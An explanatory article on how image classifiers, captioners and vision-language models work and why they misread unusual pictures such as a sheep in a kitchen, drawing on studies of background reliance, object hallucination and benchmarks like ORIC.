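# Why image classifiers and captioners misread unusual pictures, and why the errors matter

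## How a network turns a picture into a label or a sentence

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, along with a score for every label on the list. An image captioner writes a sentence about the picture, one word at a time. Both are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on pictures that people have labeled or described. Vision-language models (VLMs) now do much of this work. They are large language models that accept pictures alongside text and answer questions about the pictures.

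All of these systems can do well on ordinary photographs but badly misread unusual ones, such as a sheep in a kitchen, a bus on its side or a dog with five legs. People understand such pictures without much trouble. Following one photograph through a network helps show where the errors arise.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores the photograph of the sheep in the kitchen as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its red, green and blue. The network in Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* is old but still the easiest to follow. A variant of it won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled web photographs, by a wide margin. The network takes in a square of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Its first layer compares small patches of the picture, 11 pixels on a side, with 96 patterns learned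 in training, and passes on how strongly each pattern matches at each place. Four more layers of this kind combine those matches into features of larger and more complex things, very roughly from edges to fur to faces. Three final layers then combine the features from the whole picture and produce one number, called a logit, for each of 1,000 labels.

The wool and the cupboard doors contribute to the same sums, and nothing in this arithmetic marks the wool as part of the object or the doors as part of the room.

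A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose the list has only three labels, and the photograph yields logits of 4 for "sheep", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "refrigerator". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability, "sheep", and its confidence is that probability, 84%.

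Removing "sheep" from the list while keeping the other two logits the same raises "dog" from 11% to 73%. The evidence for a dog has not changed, but the probabilities must still add up to one, and a plain classifier has no label for "none of these". The probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of −8 and −9 would give the same 73% as 2 and 1. A classifier can therefore give "dog" a fairly high probability even when the picture matches every label poorly, which is one of several reasons why high confidence is a weak guide on strange pictures.

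### From pixels to a sentence

A list of labels is a cramped way to describe a scene, and in 2014 several groups moved to whole sentences. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, joined two networks in a design known as encoder-decoder. Karpathy and Li (2014), in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, built a close cousin. The encoder is a classifier much like the one above, already trained on ImageNet, minus its final layer of labels. What it puts out is a list of feature numbers. The decoder is a recurrent network, meaning one that carries a running memory from each word to the next. At every step it computes a logit for each word in its vocabulary, and softmax turns those into probabilities. The probability of a whole sentence $S$ for a picture $I$ is then the product of the word probabilities, or in logarithms a sum:

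$$\log p(S \mid I) = \sum_t \log p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

Here $S_t$ is the word at position $t$, and $S_0$ marks the start of the sentence. Each word depends on the picture and on all the words before it. If the decoder opens with "a dog" for our sheep, "dog" becomes part of the input, and every later word has to fit a sentence about a dog. Vinyals and colleagues reduced this effect by keeping the 20 most probable partial sentences at each step, a method called beam search. The final caption is still the sentence with the highest probability under the model, and no separate step checks it against the picture.

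The picture enters the network only once, before the first word. Vinyals and colleagues tried feeding it in at every step and got worse results, because the network overfitted to noise in the training pictures. Karpathy and Li also got better results by feeding it in only once. Captioners soon regained some access to the picture. The one in *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) can give more weight to particular parts of the image as it writes.

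The vocabulary is also a closed list. Both groups kept only words that occurred at least five times in the training captions, so their captioners cannot name a thing whose name appeared less often. This cutoff left Karpathy and Li with 8,791 words for their largest dataset.

That dataset was COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, and it influenced many captioners. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes, covering 91 kinds of object that a four-year-old would recognize. They wanted objects in cluttered, ordinary settings rather than neat portraits of single objects, so they searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car". They searched for one object alone when its category rarely appeared with others. The average picture contains 3.5 of the categories. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*,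 then had crowd workers write five captions per picture, asking them to describe the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details. The training portion has 413,915 captions for 82,783 pictures.

Some captioners often repeated sentences from their training data. Vinyals and colleagues found that their model's best caption was already in the training set 80% of the time. For Karpathy and Li's model, the figure was 60%, or 25% with a narrower search that also gave worse captions. New sentences could also be built from familiar phrases. "Man in black shirt is playing a guitar" appeared nowhere in the training data, but "man in black shirt" appeared 20 times and the guitar-playing phrase 60 times. A reused sentence is often correct for a common scene, but the training set may not contain one that fits a sheep in a kitchen.

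Another design of the period separated image recognition from sentence writing more fully. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) examined a captioner with three components. A detector listed likely words from the picture, a language model wrote 500 candidate sentences from those words without access to the picture, and a ranker picked the best match. In one case, crowd workers corrected the detector's word list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the caption got worse. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, so the new caption mentioned a person.

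### Matching pictures to text, and talking about them

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which uses neither a fixed label list nor a sentence-writing decoder. It has one encoder for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a point in the same space of numbers. CLIP was trained on 400 million picture-text pairs from the internet. As *Fine-Grained Classification* (2025) explains, a batch of N pairs gives N × N combinations of picture and text, of which N are right. Training raises the similarity of the right combinations and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones. A batch of four pairs, for example, has four right combinations and twelve wrong ones.

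To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes out candidate descriptions and takes the one whose point lies nearest the picture's. The list can include any description, such as "a sheep in a kitchen", but the procedure still returns the best-scoring entry, however poor the match. Training requires CLIP to match each picture to its caption within a random batch. Most of the wrong captions will be about something else entirely, so a rough match of subject matter should often be enough to find the right one. CLIP nevertheless handled changed conditions much better than ordinary classifiers of equal ImageNet accuracy.

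CLIP-style encoders became the front end of many VLMs. According to *LRCP* (2026), most current VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model. The language model reads and writes tokens, which are roughly words or pieces of words, and the connecting network turns picture features into tokens of the same format. *ResVision* (2026) reports that the encoder of Qwen3.8, a recent VLM, cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merges each block of four into one token, so a picture of 800 by 800 pixels becomes about 625 tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL places picture tokens in the language model's input like the tokens of any other text. The model then follows the 2014 formula with a question added, writing its answer one token at a time, each conditioned on the picture, the question and the answer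 so far.

A token covering 32 by 32 pixels is coarse. In one *ResVision* example, a VLM counted three white stripes on a photographed shoe that had four. The stripes spanned two tokens at the original size. Enlarging the whole photograph fourfold spread them over eight, and the VLM then counted correctly. A second test used strips ten tokens wide, each containing between 6 and 20 small shapes. A simple statistical readout recovered the number from the picture tokens every time, but the language model's accuracy fell to zero once there were more shapes than tokens. A wrong answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the encoder blurred the evidence or the language model failed to use it.

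Models combine pictures and text in different ways. In the model that the *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes, picture tokens never join the text sequence, and the language model uses them in only 12 of its 48 layers. The larger trend, which *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) surveys, is to train on pictures and text together rather than attach a finished encoder to a finished language model. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists Kimi K3, whose vision encoder learned from scratch by predicting the next token, among the recent examples.

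### What training favors

All these networks learn by repeated small corrections. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how much probability the right answer received, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. For the ImageNet classifier, Krizhevsky and colleagues maximized the average log probability of the correct label over all training pictures, which is equivalent to minimizing a loss equal to the negative of that average. Because the average includes every picture, a combination that appears in a thousand pictures is counted a thousand times.

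In an invented example, a training set has 1,000 photographs of sheep, 990 taken outdoors and 10 indoors. (The pattern of pictures and labels in a training set is called the training distribution.) Network A relies mostly on outdoor scenery and gives "sheep" a probability of 0.99 in the outdoor pictures and 0.05 in the indoor ones. Network B relies only on the animal and, because animals vary, gives "sheep" a probability of 0.95 in every picture. A's average loss on the sheep pictures is 0.040, lower than B's 0.051, even though A gives "sheep" such a low probability indoors. Scenery here is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training pictures but is not what makes the answer right.

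A network that reached 0.99 on all 1,000 pictures would have a lower loss than both. The ten indoor sheep make up about three quarters of A's remaining loss, so training keeps adjusting the network to improve on them. But the easiest way to reduce that loss may be to memorize those ten pictures and keep relying on scenery for the rest. And if the training set has no indoor sheep at all, the loss doesn't measure whether the network would recognize one.

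*More Than Seeing* (2026) describes joint training for VLMs in which the loss measures only how well the model predicts the text tokens. The picture therefore matters to training only as far as it helps predict the words, and it helps little when the earlier words already make the next one easy to guess.

Developers know that rare things are underrepresented in training data, but their remedies can work in opposite directions. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes finding sparse regions in the caption data and filling them with extra examples. For named things such as animals, landmarks and food, the team sampled prominent entries more heavily than rare ones, to keep broad coverage without overwhelming training. Adding pictures of rare things is different from adding rare combinations of common things, such as a sheep in a kitchen.

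### Which pictures count as unusual

An atypical input is a picture whose objects, setting, pose or parts come together in a way that is rare in the training data, though a person can still read it. Saleh, Elgammal and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a Taxonomy and Computational Models of Abnormalities in Images*, worked out the main kinds by asking people. They gathered 1,001 strange pictures, some through web searches such as "weird living room", and had four people explain in their own words what was wrong with them. That produced 21 reasons. Crowd workers then marked which reasons applied to each picture, and their answers fell into three clusters:

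- The object itself is odd. It has a strange color, texture or material, a missing or unexpected part, or the shape of some other object. The five-legged dog belongs here.
- The object is normal, but its size, pose, location or surroundings are not. This covers the sheep in the kitchen and the bus on its side.
- The scene as a whole is strange, or something unexpected is happening in it.

How strange a picture seems to people is only a rough guide to how rare such pictures are in the training data. A chair photographed from directly below is an ordinary chair, but the training data may contain very few photographs of chairs from that angle.

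Atypical inputs also differ from adversarial examples, in which an attacker computes small changes to the pixels, often invisible to a person, that make the network give a wrong answer. In a photo of a sheep in a kitchen, a person can easily see what is unusual, and the photo was not designed to fool a network.

Saleh and colleagues tested five then-current classifiers on their strange pictures. The top label from Krizhevsky and colleagues' network was wrong for 75% of them, compared with 38% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. VGG-19, a newer network, was wrong on only 30.5% of the ordinary pictures but still wrong on 76% of the strange ones. Some of the gap between strange and ordinary pictures may be due to their sources, since the strange ones came from other datasets and web searches while the ordinary ones came from ImageNet itself. That difference less easily explains why the newer network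 did no better than the older one on the strange pictures.

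## Well-known mistakes and what kind each one is

A few strange captions and labels, most from 2014 to 2018, made the problem known outside computer vision. They show four kinds of error: naming the wrong object, naming an object that is not there, failing to describe what is happening, and mistaking a written word for the thing it stands for. These kinds describe only the output, so errors of the same kind may have different causes.

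### The wrong object

Karpathy and Li's captioner described a photograph of a baby in denim overalls holding a toothbrush as "a young boy is holding a baseball bat." It described a photograph of a ferret resting its head on a black remote control as "a cat is sitting on a couch with a remote control." Karpathy and Li put both captions on their own project page, and in their paper they count two of the sample captions as failures.

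Both captions are partly right, since one picture does show a small child holding something and the other does show an animal with a remote control. The captioner probably had the word "toothbrush" available, because toothbrushes are one of COCO's object categories. Cats are also a category, but ferrets are not, so the captioner may have labeled the ferret as the nearest familiar animal.

Size may also have contributed to the mistake. Karpathy and Li note that their captioner is limited to processing one picture at one fixed resolution, and they suggest that looking at several parts of the image in turn would make more sense. A toothbrush in a baby's fist covers few pixels, so a closer look might have helped, though they did not test this on the picture.

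The parking sign is harder to explain. Vinyals and colleagues' captioner described a sign covered in stickers as a refrigerator full of food and drinks. They printed the example among captions grouped by human rating. It became famous when Marcus (2018) cited it in *Deep Learning* as evidence that such systems often cannot be trusted, even one that "otherwise seems impressive". Perhaps the captioner confused many small, colorful rectangles on an upright panel with packages on shelves, but a single caption can't confirm that.

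Marcus listed the parking sign alongside a 3D-printed turtle that a network classified as a rifle and lightly defaced stop signs that a network classified as speed limit signs. Researchers had made the turtle and the stop signs to fool networks, but the photograph of the parking sign was an ordinary one, so that error is more informative about everyday use. The captioner was also among the best of its time, and an improved version by Vinyals and colleagues tied for first place with a Microsoft Research team in the 2015 COCO captioning contest.

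Many of the animal examples come from Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who blogs about AI. In *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (Nautilus, 2018), she reported that sheep indoors were labeled as cats. Sheep on leashes were labeled as dogs, and so were sheep or goats in a person's arms. Sheep painted orange were labeled as flowers, sheep in water could be labeled as birds or polar bears, and goats in trees were labeled as birds or possibly giraffes.

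Shane used Microsoft's commercial Azure service and NeuralTalk2, a later public release of Karpathy's captioner. She collected many more mistakes, mostly from NeuralTalk2, in a Twitter thread. She doesn't specify in her article which system mislabeled each of the out-of-place animals, so we can't safely attribute the indoor cats error to Azure.

### An object that is not there

Azure did make the mistake that opens Shane's article. It mentioned sheep in its caption and tags for a photograph of a green, treeless landscape. Shane zoomed in and checked every speck but found no sheep. She shows three such landscapes and says Azure made the same mistake with every landscape of this type that she tried. Azure also tagged one of the pictures "rainbow", which she thinks was probably because the scene was wet and rainy.

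Researchers call this object hallucination, meaning that the output names an object that is not in the picture. It differs from the toothbrush error, where the baby was holding something long and thin that a captioner might confuse with a bat. Nothing in the empty field could pass for a sheep, so the word "sheep" has to come from the rest of the scene, or from what people usually write about such scenes.

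Shane thinks both sets of errors occur because the networks rely on combinations of patterns. A fur-like texture with a lot of green suggests sheep, while fur with kitchen shapes suggests a cat. That would explain why the networks report sheep in empty fields and miss them indoors. Her guess is reasonable, but her examples can't separate the effect of the grass from everything else that differs between the photographs.

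### A missed event

Cognitive scientists ran NeuralTalk2 on photographs of dramatic events. It captioned a picture of an airliner crashing as "an airplane is parked on the tarmac at an airport", and a picture of another disaster as "a group of people standing on top of a beach". The researchers used these captions to argue that the network had no causal model of the scenes it described.

Both captions name the main objects correctly, an airplane in the first and people in the second. A test that checked only the objects named could give both captions good marks. The mistake in the first is mostly the word "parked", which makes a crash sound like a routine scene and leads naturally to the airport setting.

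The training data makes this error less surprising. A captioner trained on COCO's everyday scenes would have had many examples of airplanes at airports and few, if any, of airplanes crashing. "Parked on the tarmac" describes many airplane photographs well, but the captioner had no way to detect that this airplane's position ruled it out.

A missed event can also be harder to catch than a wrong object. A reader who cannot see the photograph might doubt a caption about a refrigerator on a street corner because it sounds odd, but has no reason to doubt one about a parked airplane.

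### A written word taken for the thing

In 2021, Goh and colleagues put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP could make this error only because "iPod" was among the candidate descriptions, but the apple was in plain view and "apple" would have been the better answer.

CLIP probably learned to read because reading helped it match pictures with their text in training. Words on packaging, posters and book covers often appear in that text too, so a network that can read them finds the right match more often. A photograph of a box marked "iPod" most likely comes with text about an iPod. The paper label breaks the usual connection between a word and the object near it.

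This example is closer to a deliberate trick than the others, since somebody wrote the label and attached it. But it does not depend on invisible changes to the pixels. A person can read the same label and still easily describe the object as an apple with a piece of paper on it. The same error could also occur without anyone planning it, because shops and streets are full of words attached to things they do not name, such as a brand name on a shirt.

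### What the examples leave open

People shared these mistakes because they were funny, so they can't be used to estimate how often a system fails. If one captioner produces an absurd caption for 1% of photographs and another for 10%, then after 10,000 photographs the first has produced 100 absurd captions and the second 1,000. Either collection would fill a long Twitter thread, so people reading the threads couldn't tell that the second captioner fails ten times as often.

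To measure overall quality, Vinyals and colleagues had two crowd workers rate each caption from 1 to 4, where 4 meant no errors, 3 minor errors, 2 somewhat related to the picture, and 1 unrelated. The captioner averaged 2.72 on 1,000 COCO pictures. On Flickr8k, a smaller collection of photographs, it averaged 2.37, while captions written by people averaged 3.89. The ratings are rough, since the workers typically agreed only 65% of the time, but they suggest that the captioner was well below human quality on ordinary pictures too.

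The Keras Blog's *The limitations of deep learning* warns that "any slight departure" from the kind of pictures in the training data leads to "completely absurd captions". That claim is stronger than the examples can support, because they show only that absurd captions happen. Supporting a claim about *any* slight departure would also require counting the departures that caused no trouble.

Automatic scores can mislead in the opposite direction. Vinyals and colleagues also used BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a caption shares with captions written by people. On COCO, their captioner scored 27.7 on BLEU-4, the version that counts phrases of up to four words, while people scored 21.7. Yet human raters clearly preferred captions written by people.

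The toothbrush caption shows how this can happen. If a person had described that picture as "a young boy is holding a toothbrush", six of the eight words in "a young boy is holding a baseball bat" would match, for a score of 75 on the version of BLEU that counts single words. Captions written by people score only about 68 to 70 on that version, depending on the collection. The caption's one serious error lowers its score very little, and an anecdote is a good way to notice such a flaw in the scoring.

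The famous examples also come from a small number of systems. The baby, the ferret, the disaster captions and most of Shane's thread came from Karpathy's captioner or its successor. Karpathy and Li had released their code, so other people could easily experiment with it. Other captioners of the time may have made similar mistakes, but these examples are weaker evidence of that than they seem, because they come from one family of systems.

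A single picture can't establish what caused an error. A photograph of a sheep in a kitchen differs from a typical sheep photograph in its background, but perhaps also in its lighting, the sheep's pose and how much of the animal is visible. To find out whether the kitchen caused the error, an experimenter has to change the background and keep the sheep the same.

### The old pictures today

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) later used the photographs of the baby and the ferret as image-captioning examples in *A Definition of AGI*, which proposes a set of tests for comparing AI systems with a well-educated adult. The expected answers mention the toothbrush and the ferret. In other items, the system must say whether a picture is unusual, or what is missing from an airplane without its right wing.

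The perception part of the test has five tasks: captioning images, recognizing images, spotting oddities in images, describing short videos and spotting oddities in videos. A model gets 2 points out of 4 if it is proficient at one task, and all 4 only if it is proficient at all five. GPT-4, in its original 2023 form, got 0 because it could not take pictures as input. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, got 2.

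That score means GPT-5 was proficient at one or more of the tasks but not at all five. Hendrycks and colleagues do not break the score down further, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 was proficient at image recognition or captioning. It also doesn't show how GPT-5 described the baby or the ferret.

A leading VLM of 2026 would probably name the toothbrush correctly, but that would prove little, because the photograph and the story of the mistake have been on the web for years and may well be in its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this problem in general and advise testing models on slightly changed or similar but distinct questions. They say solving their sample questions does not mean a model has solved the task. Retesting the baby and ferret mistakes this way would mean taking new photographs of unexpected objects in people's hands, or of less common pets on couches.

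A giraffe born without spots at a Tennessee zoo in 2023 provided a natural test of this kind. In the Scientific American interview *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, Shane recalled that image-labeling programs described the animal as having a spotted coat. The programs identified the animal correctly but invented one of its features. The last known spotless giraffe was born before the internet, so their training data would have contained hardly any pictures of one. This is an anecdote, since Shane did not name the programs or say how many there were, but they could not have learned the right answer from older pictures of the same animal.

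## When the background decides what the object is

Relying on the surroundings can help with ordinary pictures, as the example of the 1,000 sheep photographs showed. Another invented example shows how it can also lead to mistakes like labeling indoor sheep as cats, which Shane saw.

Suppose a slightly blurred photograph shows a pale, woolly animal that must be either a sheep or a cat. The animal's own pixels favor sheep by 4 to 1. In the training set, meadow pictures contain 50 sheep for every cat, and kitchen pictures contain 50 cats for every sheep. If sheep and cats look the same wherever they stand, the two ratios simply multiply:

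| Setting | Animal's pixels (sheep : cat) | Setting (sheep : cat) | Combined | Probability of sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 4 : 1 | 50 : 1 | 200 : 1 | 99.5% |
| Kitchen | 4 : 1 | 1 : 50 | 4 : 50 | 7% |

If the animal is a sheep, the rule gives the right answer in the meadow and the wrong one in the kitchen. A classifier can easily learn such a rule, because adding logits multiplies odds.

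"Cat" is still the best guess for the kitchen picture, because 50 of every 54 kitchen pictures with an animal this ambiguous show cats. But a sharper photograph should change the answer. If the animal's pixels favored sheep by 1,000 to 1, the kitchen would reduce the odds of a sheep only to 20 to 1, or about 95%. So when a network mislabels a plainly visible sheep, it has probably either extracted too little information from the animal's pixels or given the kitchen too much weight. The 50-to-1 ratio comes from the training set, and it could be badly wrong on a farm where people raise orphaned lambs indoors.

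### Animals in new places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial labeling service, gave three photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside photograph, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

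To measure this properly, the researchers used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Each camera's pictures have nearly the same background, and no photographer picks the angle. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures from 10 sites in the American Southwest, then tested it at the same sites on other days and at nine new sites in the same region. Its error rate was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones.

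Cropping each picture to a box around the animal greatly reduced the errors, to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. The error rate still more than doubled at new sites, so the background outside the box can't be the whole explanation. The sites also differed in lighting, camera type and camera angle. Adding more pictures from the same sites hardly helped. Accuracy at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the cropped training pictures and 83.4% with all of them.

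Detecting animals generalized to new sites better than identifying their species. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019), Beery, Morris and Yang therefore suggested running a general animal detector first, then training a classifier for each new region on a smaller set of labeled pictures. Researchers still use the original pictures to test recognition across regions, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

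### Keeping the object and swapping the background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background more cleanly. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other pictures' backgrounds. In one version they put a dog on the background of another dog picture, and in the other they put it on a background from a random class. Both versions have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them shows how much the kind of background matters.

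ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, was right on 96.2% of the original pictures, 82.3% of those with a background from the same class and 76.3% of those with a random one. Only 6 points of the 20-point drop can be attributed to the wrong background, because accuracy fell 14 points even when the new background came from the right class. The gap between same-class and random backgrounds was 6 to 14 points across the ImageNet classifiers in the test, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes alone.

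Backgrounds alone carried a lot of information. Networks trained on backgrounds with the objects removed were right 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found at least one that made the classifier name the background's class instead. This is a worst-case figure, since they had many backgrounds to choose from, not an error rate for unusual photographs in general.

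More accurate classifiers were better at guessing from the background alone, but wrong backgrounds misled them less. Both can be true in the sheep-or-cat example if a better network learns that kitchens favor cats by 50 to 1 and also gets much stronger evidence from the animal.

More recent networks still have the problem. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked the pairings from closely related to unrelated. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower for the least related pairings than for the most related ones in all 35 models, including CLIP. They measured relatedness by how similar the representations of two labels are in trained classifiers, and rankings based on word meanings gave different accuracy curves. On some backgrounds, more often human settings than natural ones, objects were easier to recognize when they were less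 related to the background.

Bersch and colleagues also looked inside vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a grid of patches and combine them into one answer. In some of the errors, many patches pointed to the correct object but the final answer did not. For the main network they studied, the correct label was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes promoted the second-best label, depending partly on where its supporting patches lay, raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the pictures used to choose the rule. But most of the drop in accuracy on unrelated backgrounds came from pictures in which few patches pointed to the object.

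### One strange object can change the rest of the scene

Object detectors draw a box around each object they find and label it. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant from one photograph into various positions in a picture of a living room. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and called it a chair in one. With the elephant added, the detector also missed a cup and a book it had found before, and changed the label on a chair to "couch".

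To see how often this happened, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 pictures. By a fairly loose standard, the detections of the original objects changed at 20.6% of positions, often because the pasted object was covering something. When they counted only positions where it covered none of the original detections, the figure dropped to 4.5%. So a pasted object can change the detection of objects it doesn't cover, but this is much less common than the elephant pictures might suggest.

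In another picture, a detector labeled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the box around the cat did not change the label. Blanking the non-cat pixels inside the box as well changed it to "cat", and then adding random noise outside the box changed it to "dog", even though the cat's own pixels stayed the same throughout.

An unlikely combination of objects is only one possible cause of these errors. Pasting creates sharp edges that real photographs lack, and errors also appeared when Rosenfeld and colleagues copied an object to another place in its own picture. Detectors also discard boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one, so hiding one object can bring back a box for another and cause further changes. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that whether a newer detector, Grounding DINO, overlooked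 an object added to a street scene depended more on where the object was than on what it was.

*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoided pasting by sorting real COCO photographs according to how often the objects in them appear together. A skateboard, for example, usually appears with a person and rarely with a cat. Models from five families, including a VLM, scored 5 to 11 points lower when objects appeared in unusual combinations. The photographs could still differ in other ways, such as object size, but pasted edges can't explain this gap.

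A detector can also miss an object entirely when the scene is strange. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) put single objects on new natural backgrounds and tested five detectors. Missed objects rose by 90–227%, while false detections fell by 33–61%. An ordinary classifier has to pick a label, so the same difficulty would lead it to pick a wrong one.

Zlotnikov and colleagues' detectors did best when object and scene were moderately associated, and worse at both extremes. This differs from the steady decline that Bersch and colleagues found. The reason may be the scale, since Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked backgrounds by how often an object appears in that kind of scene, or the task, since detecting objects is different from classifying them. Either way, results don't always get worse as the background gets stranger.

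### People make these mistakes too

Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, placed household objects in simulated apartments. A mug might sit in its usual place, float in the air, stand somewhere unlikely or be two to four times its normal size. In other pictures, plain gray or noise replaced its surroundings. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and typed a word naming the object in a marked position.

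Every kind of oddity made people less accurate. They did worse when an object was too large for its scene, even though larger objects are normally easier to recognize. They did much worse when a small object floated in an unlikely place than when it had no surroundings.

Bomatter and colleagues also report how accurately people recognized objects pasted into photographs. For the smallest objects, people were right 18.8% of the time in a fitting scene and 5.9% in a wrong one, a loss of more than two thirds. For the largest, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 59.0%, a loss of about one sixth. This is roughly what the sheep calculation would predict, because a small object provides less evidence, so the decision depends more on the scene.

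Their own network, CRTNet, makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object with its surroundings. It then combines the two, giving the object-only prediction more weight when its confidence in that prediction is high. Even so, its accuracy on the largest objects fell from 87.7% in fitting scenes to 66.4% in wrong ones, a bigger drop than people showed.

A fifth of a second is also much less time than people usually have. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that people can recognize objects out of context but take longer to do it. With more time, a person can look again at the animal in the kitchen and perhaps strengthen the evidence from 4 to 1 to 1,000 to 1. Both people and networks therefore rely on context at a glance, and failures on large, clear objects are more informative.

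### Vision-language models and unexpected objects

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, tested whether VLMs make the same kind of error when they answer questions such as "Is there a train in the image?" They describe the answer $a$ to a question $q$ as depending on two sources of evidence:

$$P(a \mid q, \text{ROI}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(a \mid q, \text{context})$$

Li and colleagues explain errors by dividing a picture into the region of interest (ROI), where the object is, and the context, which is everything else. If the region gives nearly equal support to "yes" and "no" on whether an object is present, the context determines the answer. A model may then miss a train in an office or report a ball on an baseball field when there is no ball, as GPT-5 did in their examples. They do not measure the probabilities for the region and the context separately.

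A small first experiment used 50 questions from POPE, an earlier test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture. Half had the answer yes and half no. The researchers kept the pictures and answers but changed the object in each question. For a baseball field, they replaced "baseball bat" with "vehicle", which was also in the picture. For a country scene with a cow, they replaced "truck" with "sheep", and neither was there.

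They scored the answers by macro F1, which combines precision and completeness into one score for the yes answers and one for the no answers, then averages the two. Random guessing would score about 50.

| Model | Original questions | Changed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 96.0 | 58.0 |
| InternVL3-9B | 96.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 60.8 |

Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a drop this large, even with 50 questions. Low-level visual difficulty could still be responsible, although Li and colleagues rule it out because the pictures are identical. The vehicle may be smaller, blurrier or more hidden than the bat in the same photograph. The original 50 questions were also unusually easy. On a larger set of POPE questions, the same four models scored only 87 to 89.

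The full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO photographs. To choose objects that are present, Li and colleagues took the smaller half of the labeled objects in each picture. They gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects, asked whether each smaller one was likely to be there too, and kept those for which it answered no. To choose absent objects, they used CLIP to find a similar photograph and picked the missing objects that matched it best.

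Qwen3-VL-8B scored highest of the 18 VLMs, at 79.6, and GPT-5 scored 78.6. The four models from the small experiment scored 8 to 12 points lower than they did on POPE, a much smaller gap than the roughly 40 points on the 50 questions.

Part of this difference comes from object size. Small objects make up 45% of the ORIC set and 28% of the POPE set, while large ones make up 14% and 37%. Li and colleagues report how many of the objects that were present GPT-5 found in each size group:

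| Object size | POPE | ORIC |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 78% | 68% |
| Medium | 88% | 72% |
| Large | 94% | 84% |

GPT-5 averages about 88% on POPE and about 72% on ORIC. If POPE had ORIC's mix of object sizes, the POPE average would be about 85%, so the mix of sizes accounts for roughly 3 of the 16 points. Size could still explain some of the other 13, because the size groups are broad and ORIC's objects may be smaller or more hidden within each group.

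Using GPT-5 to select the objects could also have affected the results, since it may have favored objects that are rare in any scene. When Li and colleagues chose present objects at random, GPT-5 found 81.5% of them, compared with 71.9% under their selection method. That method combines small size with unexpectedness, so the 10-point drop can't be attributed to context alone. There is little sign that GPT-5's own filter hurt it more than other models, since the drop was about 9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 12 for InternVL3-9B.

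Li and colleagues also checked 150 of the questions about present objects by hand. They judged 82 to be strongly out of place and 65 to be borderline, and found 3 errors. Many of the questions are therefore about things that are only slightly unexpected, unlike a train in an office. Context probably causes some of the wrong answers, but for this kind of question a loss of around 10 points is more believable than a loss of 40.

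### Training on odd scenes

If a network learns to rely on the background from its training pictures, changing those pictures should help. Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the label. It did 17.3 points better on such pictures than a classifier trained on the originals, but worse on the original pictures, where the background is useful.

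Gairola and colleagues tried a milder version, pasting objects into training pictures alongside things they rarely appear with. This narrowed the performance gap between usual and unusual combinations by up to 23.0 points on computer-generated test scenes, but by at most 1.6 points on real photographs, so tests on artificial pictures can greatly overstate how well a remedy works on real ones.

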